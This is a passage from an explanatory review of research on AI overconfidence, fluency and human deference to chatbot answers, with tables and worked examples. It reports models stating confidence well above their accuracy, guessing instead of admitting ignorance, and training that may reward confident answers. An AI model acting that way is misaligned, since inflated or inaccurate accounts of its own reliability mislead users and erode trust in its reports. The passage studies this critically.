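Moore and Healy show that even a person who reasons perfectly can produce this pattern. A student might expect to score 5 out of 10 on a quiz, and expect the same of everyone else. After the quiz, she has a gut feeling about her score that is right on average but unreliable, so she sensibly moves her estimate only part of the way from 5 towards it, say 60%. She knows even less about other people's scores, so she moves her estimate of those only 30% of the way. The table shows her average estimates if everyone actually scores the same as she does.

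| | Hard quiz | Easy quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's true score | 2 | 9 |
| Her estimate of her own score | 3.2 | 7.4 |
| Her estimate of other people's scores | 4.1 | 6.2 |

A quiz taker overestimates her score on a hard quiz but thinks she did worse than the others. The reverse happens on an easy quiz, where she underestimates her score but thinks she did better than the others. This fits a puzzle in older research, in which people overrated their scores on difficult trivia, while most drivers rated themselves above average at driving, which they found easy.

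The hard-easy effect is therefore weak evidence of bad reasoning. If Anna had said 60% for all ten answers, she would have been perfectly calibrated overall but looked overconfident on the harder questions and underconfident on the easier ones. The LifeEval result is stronger evidence because the models were told how close each answer had to be, so they didn't need to guess how hard each question was.

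The reasoning models mostly did adjust their confidence. Across all LifeEval questions, they averaged 53.5% confidence and 54.2% accuracy, and their stated confidence had a 0.94 correlation with the real probability. The chat models averaged 66.5% confidence and 52.8% accuracy, with a correlation of 0.48. Claude Haiku 3 averaged about 80% confidence and barely lowered it as the questions got harder. Working through a problem before giving a number may well help, although the reasoning models were also larger or newer than some of the others. Life expectancy is also an unusually convenient subject, since the life tables may have been in the models' training data.

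### Ranges that are too narrow

Regression to the mean explains why confidence is too high on some questions and too low on others, but it doesn't explain overprecision on interval questions. Moore and Healy report that the way researchers ask for a range affects how overprecise people are, but never makes them underprecise.

Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, tested language models on FermiEval, a set of estimation problems from a school science competition, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. Answers only have to be right to the nearest power of ten, which for the pennies is ten trillion. The researchers asked the models for ranges that were 99% certain to contain the answer. On average, the ranges contained it about 65% of the time.

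The models were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Grok model, which Epstein and colleagues call Grok-3-mini in one place and Grok 4 Fast in another. All three were cheap when the study came out, so the 65% figure is weak evidence about today's strongest models.

A range should get wider as the required certainty goes up. But GPT-4o-mini's ranges contained the truth 63% of the time when the researchers asked for 90% certainty, 59% when they asked for 95%, and 64% when they asked for 99%. The requested certainty was therefore almost useless for predicting how often a range would be right.

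Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model considers only some of the possibilities its information supports, and answers as if there were no others. If those possibilities hold 65% of the probability, even a range covering all of them will contain the truth only 65% of the time. They devised this idea to explain the plateau, so its fit with the plateau is weak support. They also found that widening every range by a margin learned from 500 other questions brought the success rate close to 99%. The ranges were evidently too narrow in a consistent enough way that someone with the answers to other questions could correct them, but a person asking a chatbot for one estimate has no such margin.

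She might instead ask the chatbot how sure it is. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) asked six models that anyone can download, from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, how likely a given answer was to be right. The answer appeared either as the model's own earlier reply or as something the user had written. Average confidence in the same answers was 16 to 27 points higher when they appeared as the model's own, depending on how the researchers asked.

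The same researchers compared each model before and after the later stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. That training made the models about 4 points more accurate but widened the average gap between confidence and accuracy by about 13 points. Michael and colleagues suggest that people's preferences may be one reason. Developers train assistants on people's ratings of their answers, so if people prefer confident answers, the training will reward confidence.

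### Guessing instead of saying "I don't know"

More recent figures measure a related problem, guessing when the model doesn't know the answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) that on a test of factual knowledge, GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) gave rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 ran at maximum effort, a setting that lets a model work longer before it replies.

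Artificial Analysis calls this figure the "hallucination rate". Of the questions GPT-6.2 Astra didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to 59% instead of declining. The name makes it easy to misread the figure as the share of all the model's answers that are false. The rate leaves out a lot, as a comparison of two hypothetical models shows.

| Out of 100 questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
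| Right answers | 80 | 50 |
| Wrong answers | 12 | 10 |
| "I don't know" | 8 | 40 |
| Guessing rate | 60% | 20% |
| Share of its answers that are wrong | 13% | 17% |

Model A's guessing rate is three times model B's, yet an answer from A can be slightly more likely to be right, because A gets more questions right overall. A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would have a guessing rate of zero. The rate also doesn't use confidence ratings, so it can't show whether a model is calibrated.

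The rate is useful to users because it measures how often a model gives a false answer when asked about a fact it lacks. At 59%, a user will get a false answer more often than an admission of ignorance, while at 4% she will nearly always get the admission. The range from 4% to 59% among leading models of the same season also shows that a highly capable model doesn't have to guess often.

### How certainty passes to the reader

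This would matter little if readers discounted what models told them, and Sun and colleagues tested whether they do. In their main experiment with advice, they analyzed data from 1,161 people, who each answered ten yes-or-no questions that required reasoning from facts. Participants also stated how likely each answer was to be right, and the payment scheme rewarded honest figures. They then saw the questions again and had a chance to revise. A control group received no advice, a second group saw the answer of GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1, and another saw that answer with the model's stated confidence.

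People's accuracy rose by 5.6 points when they saw the model's answer, and by about 7 when they also saw its confidence. But their confidence rose more than their accuracy. They were already overconfident by about 4 points, and seeing the answer alone added 4.2 points to that, while seeing both added 7.6.

The participants saw no explanation, only a single line stating, for example, that GPT-4o had answered "Yes". Eloquence therefore can't account for their rise in confidence, although it may raise confidence further when a model explains its answer. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made readers more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

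Showing the model's confidence did harm because the figures were far too high. On the 2,000 questions the experimenters drew from, GPT-4o was right 68% of the time, but its stated confidence averaged 94%. The corresponding figures were 81% and 96% for o1, and 62% and 85% for Llama 3.1. More accurate confidence figures might have had a better effect.

The models' confidence figures did contain useful information, but they couldn't be taken literally. On a larger set of questions, Sun and colleagues fitted a line relating each model's stated confidence to its accuracy. For GPT-4o, the line gives an accuracy of 80% when the model stated 100% confidence and about 54% when it stated 90%, which is barely better than a coin toss on a yes-or-no question. A reader who takes the figures literally will miss that a small drop in stated confidence signals a much larger drop in accuracy.

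When the model's confidence was above 90%, people who saw only its answer became about 10 points more accurate, and their overconfidence almost didn't change. When the model's confidence was lower, seeing the answer didn't improve their accuracy, but their overconfidence rose by about 13 points. They had no way to tell doubtful answers from good ones, and treated them much the same.

Nearly all of the effect came from answers people had been unsure of. When their initial confidence was below the median, the model's answer raised accuracy by 8.6 points and overconfidence by 7.0. When the model's confidence was also shown, accuracy rose by 11.9 points and overconfidence by 14.1. Neither measure changed much when people had initially been fairly sure.

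The worst results came when the person and the model were both unsure, which was about a fifth of all cases. In those cases the models were right 50% of the time, while people alone had been right 54% of the time. Seeing the model's answer may have lowered people's accuracy, by about 4 points, and it raised their overconfidence by about 19 points. Unsure people are the most likely to ask for help, and on these questions the help made them more confident but no more accurate.

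### How much of the rise is earned

Confidence should rise when people get good advice, and we can calculate by how much. Suppose Emma is right on 65% of yes-or-no questions, a model is right on 70%, and their mistakes are independent. Both are right 45.5% of the time and both are wrong 10.5% of the time, so they agree on 56% of questions. When they agree, they are right 45.5 times out of 56, or 81% of the time, so Emma can raise her confidence from 65% to 81% without being overconfident.

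When they disagree, the model is right only 56% of the time. Emma should switch to its answer, but with less confidence than she had in her own. Averaged over all the questions, her confidence should come to 70%, which is also her new accuracy. A gain of 5 points in accuracy earns an average gain of 5 points in confidence, even though it justifies a much larger jump on some answers and a fall on others. (If Emma formed her opinion from the same websites that the model learned from, their mistakes will overlap, and agreement should reassure her less.)

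The unearned part of a rise in confidence is therefore the average rise in confidence minus the average rise in accuracy. Both should be measured against a comparison group, because people may become more confident just by looking at a question twice. Sun and colleagues report the figures needed for this calculation.

| | Second look only | Model's answer | Answer and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
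| Accuracy, before and after | 64.8% → 65.2% | 63.0% → 69.0% | 62.4% → 69.9% |
| Confidence, before and after | 68.1% → 69.2% | 66.7% → 77.7% | 68.5% → 84.5% |
| Rise in accuracy beyond a second look | – | 5.6 | 7.1 |
| Rise in confidence beyond a second look | – | 9.9 | 14.9 |
| Unearned part | – | 4.3 | 7.8 |

The last row differs slightly from the researchers' reported 4.2 and 7.6 because the averages here are rounded. When people saw only the answer, more than half of their extra confidence was justified, compared with a little less than half when they also saw the model's confidence. By the same calculation, about 6 points of the confidence increase in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment were unjustified.

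People can try this on themselves by writing down their confidence before and after consulting a model and looking up the answers later. They need a lot of answers, because with only twenty, luck typically moves accuracy by about 10 points, which would hide an effect as small as the one Sun and colleagues found. And since the calculation uses averages, it would miss a problem like Anna's.

### People who overrate their scores with and without AI

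In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the law-school admission test. Participants had ChatGPT available and had to send it at least one message per problem. They solved 12.98 problems on average, compared with 9.45 for 3,543 people who had done the same problems without AI in an earlier study. But they believed they had solved 16.50, so they overestimated their score by about three and a half points.

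In a second study, the researchers assigned 245 people to use ChatGPT and 207 to work without it, and promised participants extra money for accurately estimating their own scores.

| Out of 20 problems | Without AI | With ChatGPT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 9.71 | 13.31 | +3.60 |
| Average estimate of own score | 13.62 | 17.13 | +3.51 |
| Overestimation | 3.91 | 3.82 | −0.09 |

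In the second study, people with ChatGPT scored higher than people without it, and their estimates of their own scores were higher by about the same amount, so both groups overrated themselves by almost 4 points. This result doesn't support the headline of the university's announcement, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, or Koch's description of the gap between performance and self-assessment as widening with AI. In the first study, the researchers estimated that the bias was about twice as large with AI, but they were comparing their participants with people someone else had recruited years earlier. The second study is the better comparison because both groups took part under the same conditions.

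Ratings of single answers also suggest that people were less overconfident with ChatGPT, if the ratings are treated as probabilities. In the second study, people with ChatGPT were about 85% confident on average and right 67% of the time, a gap of 18 points. People without it were about 75% confident and right 49% of the time, a gap of roughly 27. The hard-easy effect predicts this difference, since ChatGPT made a hard test easier. But ChatGPT didn't improve discrimination. The AUC was 0.62 with it and 0.61 without it, so people in both groups were only slightly more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones.

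This is compatible with Sun and colleagues' findings. Their participants started out overconfident by only 4 points and gained about 6 points in accuracy, whereas the law-school problems were so hard that people were very overconfident before any AI was involved. Whether a model adds to overconfidence seems to depend on both how much it improves people's accuracy and how much it raises their confidence.

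Fernandes and colleagues also asked participants how well they understood AI. In both studies, people who claimed more technical understanding overestimated their scores by more. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, told Aalto University that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". But the correlation was about 0.2, so claimed understanding accounted for only roughly 4% of the variation in overestimation. Participants also rated their own understanding, and people who overrate their scores may overrate their knowledge of AI too. The result is a good reason to doubt that knowing how AI works protects people from overconfidence, but it is weak evidence that the knowledge causes it.

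The Dunning-Kruger effect is the finding that the people who do worst on a test overrate themselves most. In a statistical model that allowed for chance errors in self-assessment, the effect appeared among people working alone but not among people using ChatGPT. Copying may explain this more than self-knowledge does. ChatGPT alone solved 13.65 problems on average, and many participants scored 14, so they had fewer differences in performance to notice. Aalto University reports that most participants rarely sent more than one message per problem. The average in the first study was 2.4, so a minority presumably sent many more.

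### Confidence in the answer and confidence in oneself

People who say they did well with a model may be rating the model rather than themselves. The first study by Fernandes and colleagues included questions that help separate the two. Participants' estimates of how many problems they would solve without AI barely changed, from 11.64 before the test to 11.61 afterwards. Their estimates of how many ChatGPT would solve by itself rose from 16.54 to 17.74, about 4 more than it actually solved. So people seem to have overrated their joint score largely because they overrated ChatGPT.

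In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked people to plan events such as a camping trip or a staff retreat. Before and after each plan, people rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI's information on a scale from 1 to 7.

In a first study, 200 people could choose whether to ask ChatGPT for advice. They asked for it on 81% of the events, and more often when they had little confidence in themselves or a lot of confidence in the AI. People became more confident in the AI after asking for advice and more confident in themselves after declining it. Because people who choose to ask may differ from people who don't, a second study randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice or none on two of four events.

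Receiving advice raised people's confidence in the AI. Colombatto and colleagues conclude that it also raised their confidence in themselves, but the evidence for this is weaker. Advice made no difference to self-confidence for people with average confidence beforehand. People who started out unsure of themselves ended up somewhat more confident than similar people who got no advice, and people who started out sure ended up somewhat less confident. This pattern was only just statistically significant.

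The researchers had secretly removed three important steps from each piece of advice. People who received advice included 17.9% of these steps in their plans, compared with 24.7% for people who didn't. Yet by a broader measure, plans written with advice were more complete, covering 55.5% of the steps in a model answer compared with 43.5%. ChatGPT did the scoring. A planner with advice had good reason to feel more confident in her long, detailed list, but not to feel surer that nothing was missing, since she was more likely to have missed the steps the advice left out.

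Self-confidence gained from a model could be a lasting problem if it carried over to tasks people do alone. Colombatto and colleagues checked this on the final event, which everyone planned without advice. People who had received advice earlier were no more confident in themselves than people who had not. But in an experiment by Jingshu Li and colleagues, which Koch describes, people's confidence in their own judgments moved towards the confidence an AI system expressed and stayed there after the AI was gone. The results may differ because the event-planning advice came with no statement of confidence. If so, a model that attaches a high confidence percentage to its answers would affect people's self-confidence for longer than one that only gives the answers.

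## Fluency mistaken for evidence

Participants in Sun and colleagues' study became more confident after reading one line with a model's answer. A chatbot usually gives several paragraphs of orderly prose, and readers may treat the quality of the writing as a reason to believe the answer.

### What fluency is

Fluency is how easily people can read and understand a text, whether or not it is true. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) similarly defines fluent text as "grammatical, coherent, and natural to read", and its graders had to ignore whether the text was accurate.

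Fluency is easy to confuse with other qualities of an answer. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a museum opens on Mondays. "The museum welcomes visitors throughout the week" is fluent but unclear, because the reader can't tell whether that includes Mondays. "It opens at 9:30, with last entry at 5:15" adds detail, and "It is definitely open" adds stated confidence. None of these is support, meaning something the reader would be more likely to find if the claim were true than if it were false. The museum's own list of opening hours would be support, even if it were badly laid out and full of typos.

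### Statements that are easy to read

In the classic experiment on ease of reading and belief, Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, showed 229 students 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" and varied only the color of the letters. Some statements were in blue or red, which were easy to read on the white background, and others were in harder-to-read colors such as yellow or light blue. Students judged the hard-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easy-to-read ones more often.

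The color effect was small, at 0.13 standard deviations. Repeating a statement also makes it easier to process and has a larger effect, about 0.49 standard deviations across pooled studies. The color effect may not be reliable. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, ran two online studies in which people read high-contrast statements faster but did not judge them true more often. When they combined their results with the published ones, the effect looked less robust than psychologists had thought.

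Treating ease of processing as a sign of truth is often sensible. A claim is easier to take in when it fits what people know or they have heard it from many others, and such claims are more often true. Ease misleads when it comes from something irrelevant, such as the color of the letters. People can unlearn the habit to some extent. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, taught participants to associate ease with falsehood, and found this harder to teach when the ease came from repetition than when it came from color.

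These experiments used single, equally well-written sentences about geography or trivia. They make it plausible that smooth prose increases belief, but they didn't test whether it does.

### Explanations that feel like understanding

A smooth explanation can also leave readers thinking they understand more than they do. The best-known evidence comes from Rozenblit and Keil. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure, in which participants rated how well they understood how 48 things work, such as zippers and can openers, on a scale from 1 to 7. After writing step-by-step explanations of four of them, participants rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth, and found it was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

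Rozenblit and Keil's participants overrated what they knew before trying to explain it, which differs slightly from overrating what they learned from someone else's explanation. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* connects the two by suggesting that people watching an explanation mistake following what happens for understanding why it happens. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that easy access to AI answers will make the illusion worse, but doesn't measure this. A reader can try Rozenblit and Keil's test herself by closing the chat and writing out the steps. That would reveal a gap in her understanding but not an error in the explanation, since people can understand a false explanation.

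### The argument against trusting fluent answers

The concern about language models rests on an argument with four steps:

1. Readers treat easy, detailed writing as a sign that the writer knows the subject.
2. Among human writers, this sign carries some information.
3. In text from language models it carries less, because right and wrong answers are equally well written.
4. Readers who keep using the sign are therefore misled.

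*Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls mistaking fluency for evidence the "Fluency Trap". The paper draws on signaling theory, which holds that a sign is trustworthy when it is too hard to fake. Polished writing used to take education and editing, but a model now produces it with almost no effort from the user.

A hypothetical example shows how fluency can mislead a reader. Suppose 60% of people who answer a question are right, and 80% of those who are right write well, compared with 40% of those who are wrong. Good writing then doubles the odds that an answer is right, from 60:40 to 120:40, so a reader who sees it can be 75% sure. Now suppose a language model is also right 60% of the time, but writes well in 99% of its right answers and 98% of its wrong ones. Good writing should then raise the reader's confidence only from 60% to about 60.2%. If she doubles the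 odds out of habit, she will be 75% sure, which is about 15 points too high.

### Job applications before and after ChatGPT

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) examines what happened to hiring for coding jobs on Freelancer.com when tailored proposals became easy to write. Workers on the site send employers a price and a short written proposal. Before language models came into wide use, tailoring the proposal closely to the job improved a worker's chances of being hired. Raising the tailoring score by one standard deviation helped as much as asking for $26 less, when most bids for these jobs were between $30 and $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because it took effort, and workers who made the effort were more likely to complete the job.

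Once language models were common, how well a hired worker had tailored their proposal no longer predicted whether they would finish the job. Among proposals that workers wrote with the site's own AI tool, the more tailored ones took less effort.

This indirectly supports the claims that human writing carries information and that easily produced machine writing can remove it. The evidence is about tailoring as a sign of a worker's ability, rather than fluency as a sign that a statement is true.

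Evidence from the same market suggests that readers don't always keep relying on a sign after it stops working. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, examined more than five million applications to Freelancer.com jobs, submitted before and after the site introduced its AI tool in April 2023. The correlation between tailoring and getting a reply from the employer fell by 52%. The drop was immediate, and it was larger among experienced employers. Employers also began to rely more on workers' reputation scores.

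But an employer on this site received about 50 applications for each job and could see that many had suddenly become well tailored. Someone using a chatbot sees one answer at a time and may never learn whether it was right, so she will probably adjust more slowly.

Readers can be worse off even when they aren't fooled, because they lose a sign that used to help them. Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which proposals revealed nothing, and found that employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Cui and colleagues found no overall change in hiring or job completion in the months after the tool arrived, though they regard this result as preliminary.

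### Do right and wrong answers read alike?

Models do sometimes express doubt, and their text is not reliably more fluent than human writing. *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025) found that model-written articles used less certain language than human-written ones and were harder to read. But doubt helps a reader only if it appears more often in wrong answers. If a model hedges everything, the hedging doesn't help her tell which answers are wrong.

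A stronger objection is that fluent answers are more often right as models improve. If a model is right 95% of the time, the reader who doubles the odds out of habit will be 97.4% sure, which is overconfident by only 2.4 points instead of 15. Mistaking fluency for evidence does little harm on questions that a model nearly always gets right. But the reader still can't use the writing to find the 5% of answers that are wrong. She may also ask about an obscure subject on which the same model is right much less often, and its answers may be just as fluent.

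Zhang and colleagues tested whether 81 people could tell short, true academic summaries from fabricated ones, which included details such as a nonexistent "Hua Dynasty". They matched the false summaries to the true ones in length, tone and scholarly style, and excluded people with expertise in the topics. Readers without any label or other aid rated the false summaries 6.28 on average and the true ones 5.78, on a scale from 0 (fabricated) to 10 (factual), a difference small enough to be due to chance.

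The experiment shows that non-experts can't spot a careful fabrication by its style, but the researchers came close to building that result into the design. The comparison is also flawed because, when readers had no aid, the true summary was always about quantum computing, while the false ones were about silk and matcha tea. Readers may have found quantum computing less familiar. Nobody read a clumsy version of any summary, so the results don't show that fluent writing caused anyone to believe one.

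### What readers learn from a model's explanation

Steyvers and colleagues used explanations that models had generated. In their main experiments, 301 people each rated 40 answers, and they found two gaps between the readers' confidence and the models' internal probabilities. The calibration gap is the difference in calibration error, and the discrimination gap is the difference in AUC. They calculated calibration error by grouping answers by confidence, measuring the distance between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging those distances with more weight on larger groups.

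| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error (lower is better)** | | | |
| Model's internal probability | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Readers, ordinary explanations | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Readers, wording matched to the model's probability | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| **AUC (higher is better)** | | | |
| Model's internal probability | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Readers, ordinary explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
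| Readers, wording matched to the model's probability | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

With GPT-4o (specifically, the smaller GPT-4o mini), readers were nearly as well calibrated as the model, but they were as poor as the other readers at telling right answers from wrong ones. The size of the calibration errors depends partly on the questions, because Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence. GPT-4o mini got 63% of the selected questions right, compared with 85% of the larger set they came from.

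The researchers then varied the length of the explanations. The shortest version had no explanation, only the answer and how sure the model was, in about nine words. Short explanations had a median of 24 to 34 words, depending on the model, and long ones 64 to 115. People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with none, and most confident in those with long ones. But the AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, so the extra words did not help people spot errors. This is good evidence that readers take detail as a sign of knowledge even when it doesn't help them judge whether an answer is right.

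Both gaps narrowed when the wording reflected the model's doubts, as the table shows. The researchers made versions of each explanation that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". For each answer, they then kept only the ratings from people who happened to have seen the version that fitted the model's internal probability. With GPT-3.5, for example, "not sure" fitted probabilities up to 65% and "sure" fitted those above 75%.

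The researchers simulated an assistant that worked this way by selecting ratings afterwards, so nobody in the study used one. They also chose the cut-offs that scored best on the same data, which makes the improvement look somewhat larger than it would be with new questions. With GPT-3.5, the average AUC over all the cut-offs they tried was 0.65, still better than the 0.59 for ordinary explanations.

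Matching the wording to the model's probability helped participants judge how confident to be in its answers, but it didn't make their own answers more accurate. This was because people who knew which answers to doubt still didn't know what to choose instead. On the multiple-choice questions, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Outside an experiment, people who doubted an answer could look it up or risk less on it.

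### A conversational manner

Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, tested whether a chatbot's conversational style affects how much people believe it. They told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a prepared list and received false information in either a highly conversational or a less conversational style. People found the information more credible when the style was more conversational. Liao calls some of the claims "ridiculous", such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

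Liao and Sundar attribute the effect to the negative machine heuristic, the assumption that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgments or detect emotions. A conversational style made people less inclined to assume this. If they are right, the style worked by making the chatbot seem less like a machine, which is different from making its claims easier to read.

The experiment shows that a conversational style led people to give more credence to false medical claims, even though the style has nothing to do with medicine. Because every answer was false, the experiment can't show whether the style makes people worse at telling true from false. The style might increase belief in true answers just as much, which would be a benefit with a chatbot that is usually right.

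### Visible reasoning

Chatbots often show users a reasoning model's intermediate steps, or a summary of them. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) argues that this display encourages people to defer to the model. Phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" resemble a person thinking, so users come to see the model as capable of judgment. They defer when they also believe that the model has superior knowledge or intelligence, since people don't take advice from everyone they consider capable of judgment. The steps shown may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Lack and colleagues conclude that developers should not present such steps as explanations, and that users should not ask models for reasons.

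Their argument is conceptual and includes no experiment, but an earlier experiment tests part of it. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam that were too hard for most of them to solve. Each person saw eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for judging them correctly. Each of the five groups of 25 people saw something different alongside the answers.

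| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the full reasoning accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers than people who saw nothing, and no more of the wrong ones. They judged the answers better, so these results don't support the abstract's claim that visible reasoning makes people accept answers "regardless of their correctness". That claim fits one-sided arguments for the answer more closely, because they also raised acceptance of wrong answers, by 4 points. Only the people who saw both sides were noticeably better at rejecting wrong answers.

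Each percentage comes from only about 100 judgments, so chance alone typically moves the difference between two groups by about 7 points. The increase from 60% to 75% is probably real, but the effects on wrong answers could all be due to chance.

The experiment also asked people whether each explanation helped them understand how the model had reached its answer. Those who found the full reasoning helpful accepted the answer 87% of the time, and 56% of their judgments were correct. For those who did not, the figures were 36% and 67%. People may have mistaken a feeling of understanding for evidence, or they may have called the reasoning helpful because they already believed the answer. The second explanation fits *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), which planted errors in models' reasoning and found that people's trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the conclusion. Those who trusted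 the model more also noticed fewer of the errors.

Visible reasoning can also include signs of doubt. In *ReTrace* (2025), a small study of ways to display reasoning, some participants became more doubtful when they saw repeated hesitation and self-checking in the model's reasoning. Most, however, said they trusted the reasoning more when they found it easier to follow. A tidy summary may therefore remove useful signs of doubt.

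### Changing the wording but not the content

To measure the effect of fluency alone, an experiment would have to keep an answer's claims, length, tone and stated confidence the same and change only how smoothly it reads. None of these experiments did that with a model's answers.

Reber and Schwarz came closest to isolating ease of reading, since their statements differed only in color, but they did not test prose style. In their main experiment, Steyvers and colleagues changed more than the wording. When asked to explain why it was unsure, the model sometimes gave new arguments. One explanation began with doubts about answer A and ended with the claim that D was correct. In an additional experiment with 81 people, they had the models rewrite one existing explanation to sound unsure, somewhat sure or very sure. The physics in their published example is nearly word for word the same in all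 three versions. Matching these versions to the model's probability improved readers' AUC about as much as in the main experiment, so people evidently respond to stated confidence even when the reasons stay almost the same.

*Lost Before Translation* (2026) comes closer to testing the effect of polish. The researchers passed two texts about artificial sweeteners, one cautious and one assertive, from one AI model to the next for about a hundred rewrites. Readers rated the final versions of both texts as more credible than the originals, and the assertive text's rating rose from 3.65 to 4.41. But the models also made cautious language more assertive as they polished it, so the study can't separate the effect of polish from that of stated confidence. Readers' intentions to act on the texts did not change accordingly.

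There is therefore better evidence that readers respond to length and stated confidence than that they respond to fluency itself. To test fluency directly, researchers could take true and false answers from a model and write a smooth and a clumsy version of each, with the same facts and about the same number of words. If people believed the smooth versions more, whether or not the answers were true, they would be mistaking fluency for evidence.

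### One false claim written three ways

Osorno, the city in Reber and Schwarz's example, is in Chile. Suppose a chatbot puts it in Peru, in one of three ways:

- "Osorno is in Peru."
- "Osorno, a market city surrounded by dairy farms, lies in southern Peru, a short drive from several volcanic lakes."
- "According to an official report, Osorno is in Peru."

The sentence alone deserves as much confidence as the model's record on similar questions justifies. If the model is right about 90% of the time and the reader knows nothing about Osorno, she can reasonably be 90% sure of the answer, even though it is wrong in this case.

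The longer sentence adds no evidence about the country. The farms and lakes are real, but they are in Chile, and a reader who remembers them may wrongly take them as confirmation. The added details can only make the whole sentence less likely to be true, because the farms, the lakes and the country all have to be right. But they give her more to check, and a search for the lakes would lead her to Chile.

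Mentioning an official report makes the claim sound supported, and a real report would support it, but the sentence doesn't give a publisher, date, or title. A model can add "according to an official report" to a false claim as easily as to a true one, so the phrase should hardly change the reader's confidence. It also gives her nothing to look up that could reveal the mistake. If the chatbot had named Peru's 2017 census, she could have searched it for Osorno and failed to find the city.

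Even a named source needs checking before it counts as evidence, since models can invent titles or cite documents that don't support the claim. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues gave people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the researchers had picked the citations at random. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less, perhaps because of what they found or because they were already suspicious.

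## Uncritical deference: following advice whether or not it is right

Uncritical deference means adopting a model's answers almost as readily when they are wrong as when they are right. People who trust an answer more because it comes with randomly chosen citations are not judging whether it is right, and they can treat a model's advice in general the same way.

### Measuring deference

The test for uncritical deference is the gap between how often a person follows right advice and how often they follow wrong advice. David copied everything the model told him, so he followed 100% of both and his gap is zero. Clara accepted the right answers and rejected half of the wrong ones, so her gap is 50 percentage points.

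Uncritical deference combines a small gap with a high rate of following advice. A small gap alone doesn't show deference, because someone who distrusts chatbots and follows only 20% of both their correct and their incorrect advice has a gap of zero.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people tell a signal from noise. The theory combines the rates at which a person follows right and wrong advice into a measure called d′ ("d-prime"). It converts each rate to a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2, and d′ is the position for right advice minus the position for wrong advice. Like AUC, d′ measures discrimination, but it is based on what people do instead of how confident they say they are. It also gives more weight to a gap in percentage points near the ends of the scale. A person who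 follows 99% of right advice and 89% of wrong advice has a d′ of 1.1, while someone who follows 55% and 45%, also a 10-point gap, has a d′ of only 0.25.

People can follow more advice without getting better at judging it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI system gave right advice 75% of the time, and people saw the advice in simpler or richer displays. A richer display raised the rate of following right advice from 67.8% to 77.4% and the rate of following wrong advice from 56.2% to 64.6%, so the gap between the two rates stayed at about 12 points. The share of cases in which people accepted right advice or rejected wrong advice still rose from about 62% to 67%, because most of the extra advice they followed was right.

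A person's answer can also match the advice even if they didn't follow it. Suppose George never reads the chatbot's replies. He solves half of a set of puzzles and gives the tempting wrong answer to the other half. If the chatbot's wrong answers are the tempting ones, George will match half of its right advice and half of its wrong advice, so he will look like someone who follows advice whether or not it is right. To rule this out, researchers need to know what people answer without the advice.

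### Offloading, automation bias and well-founded trust

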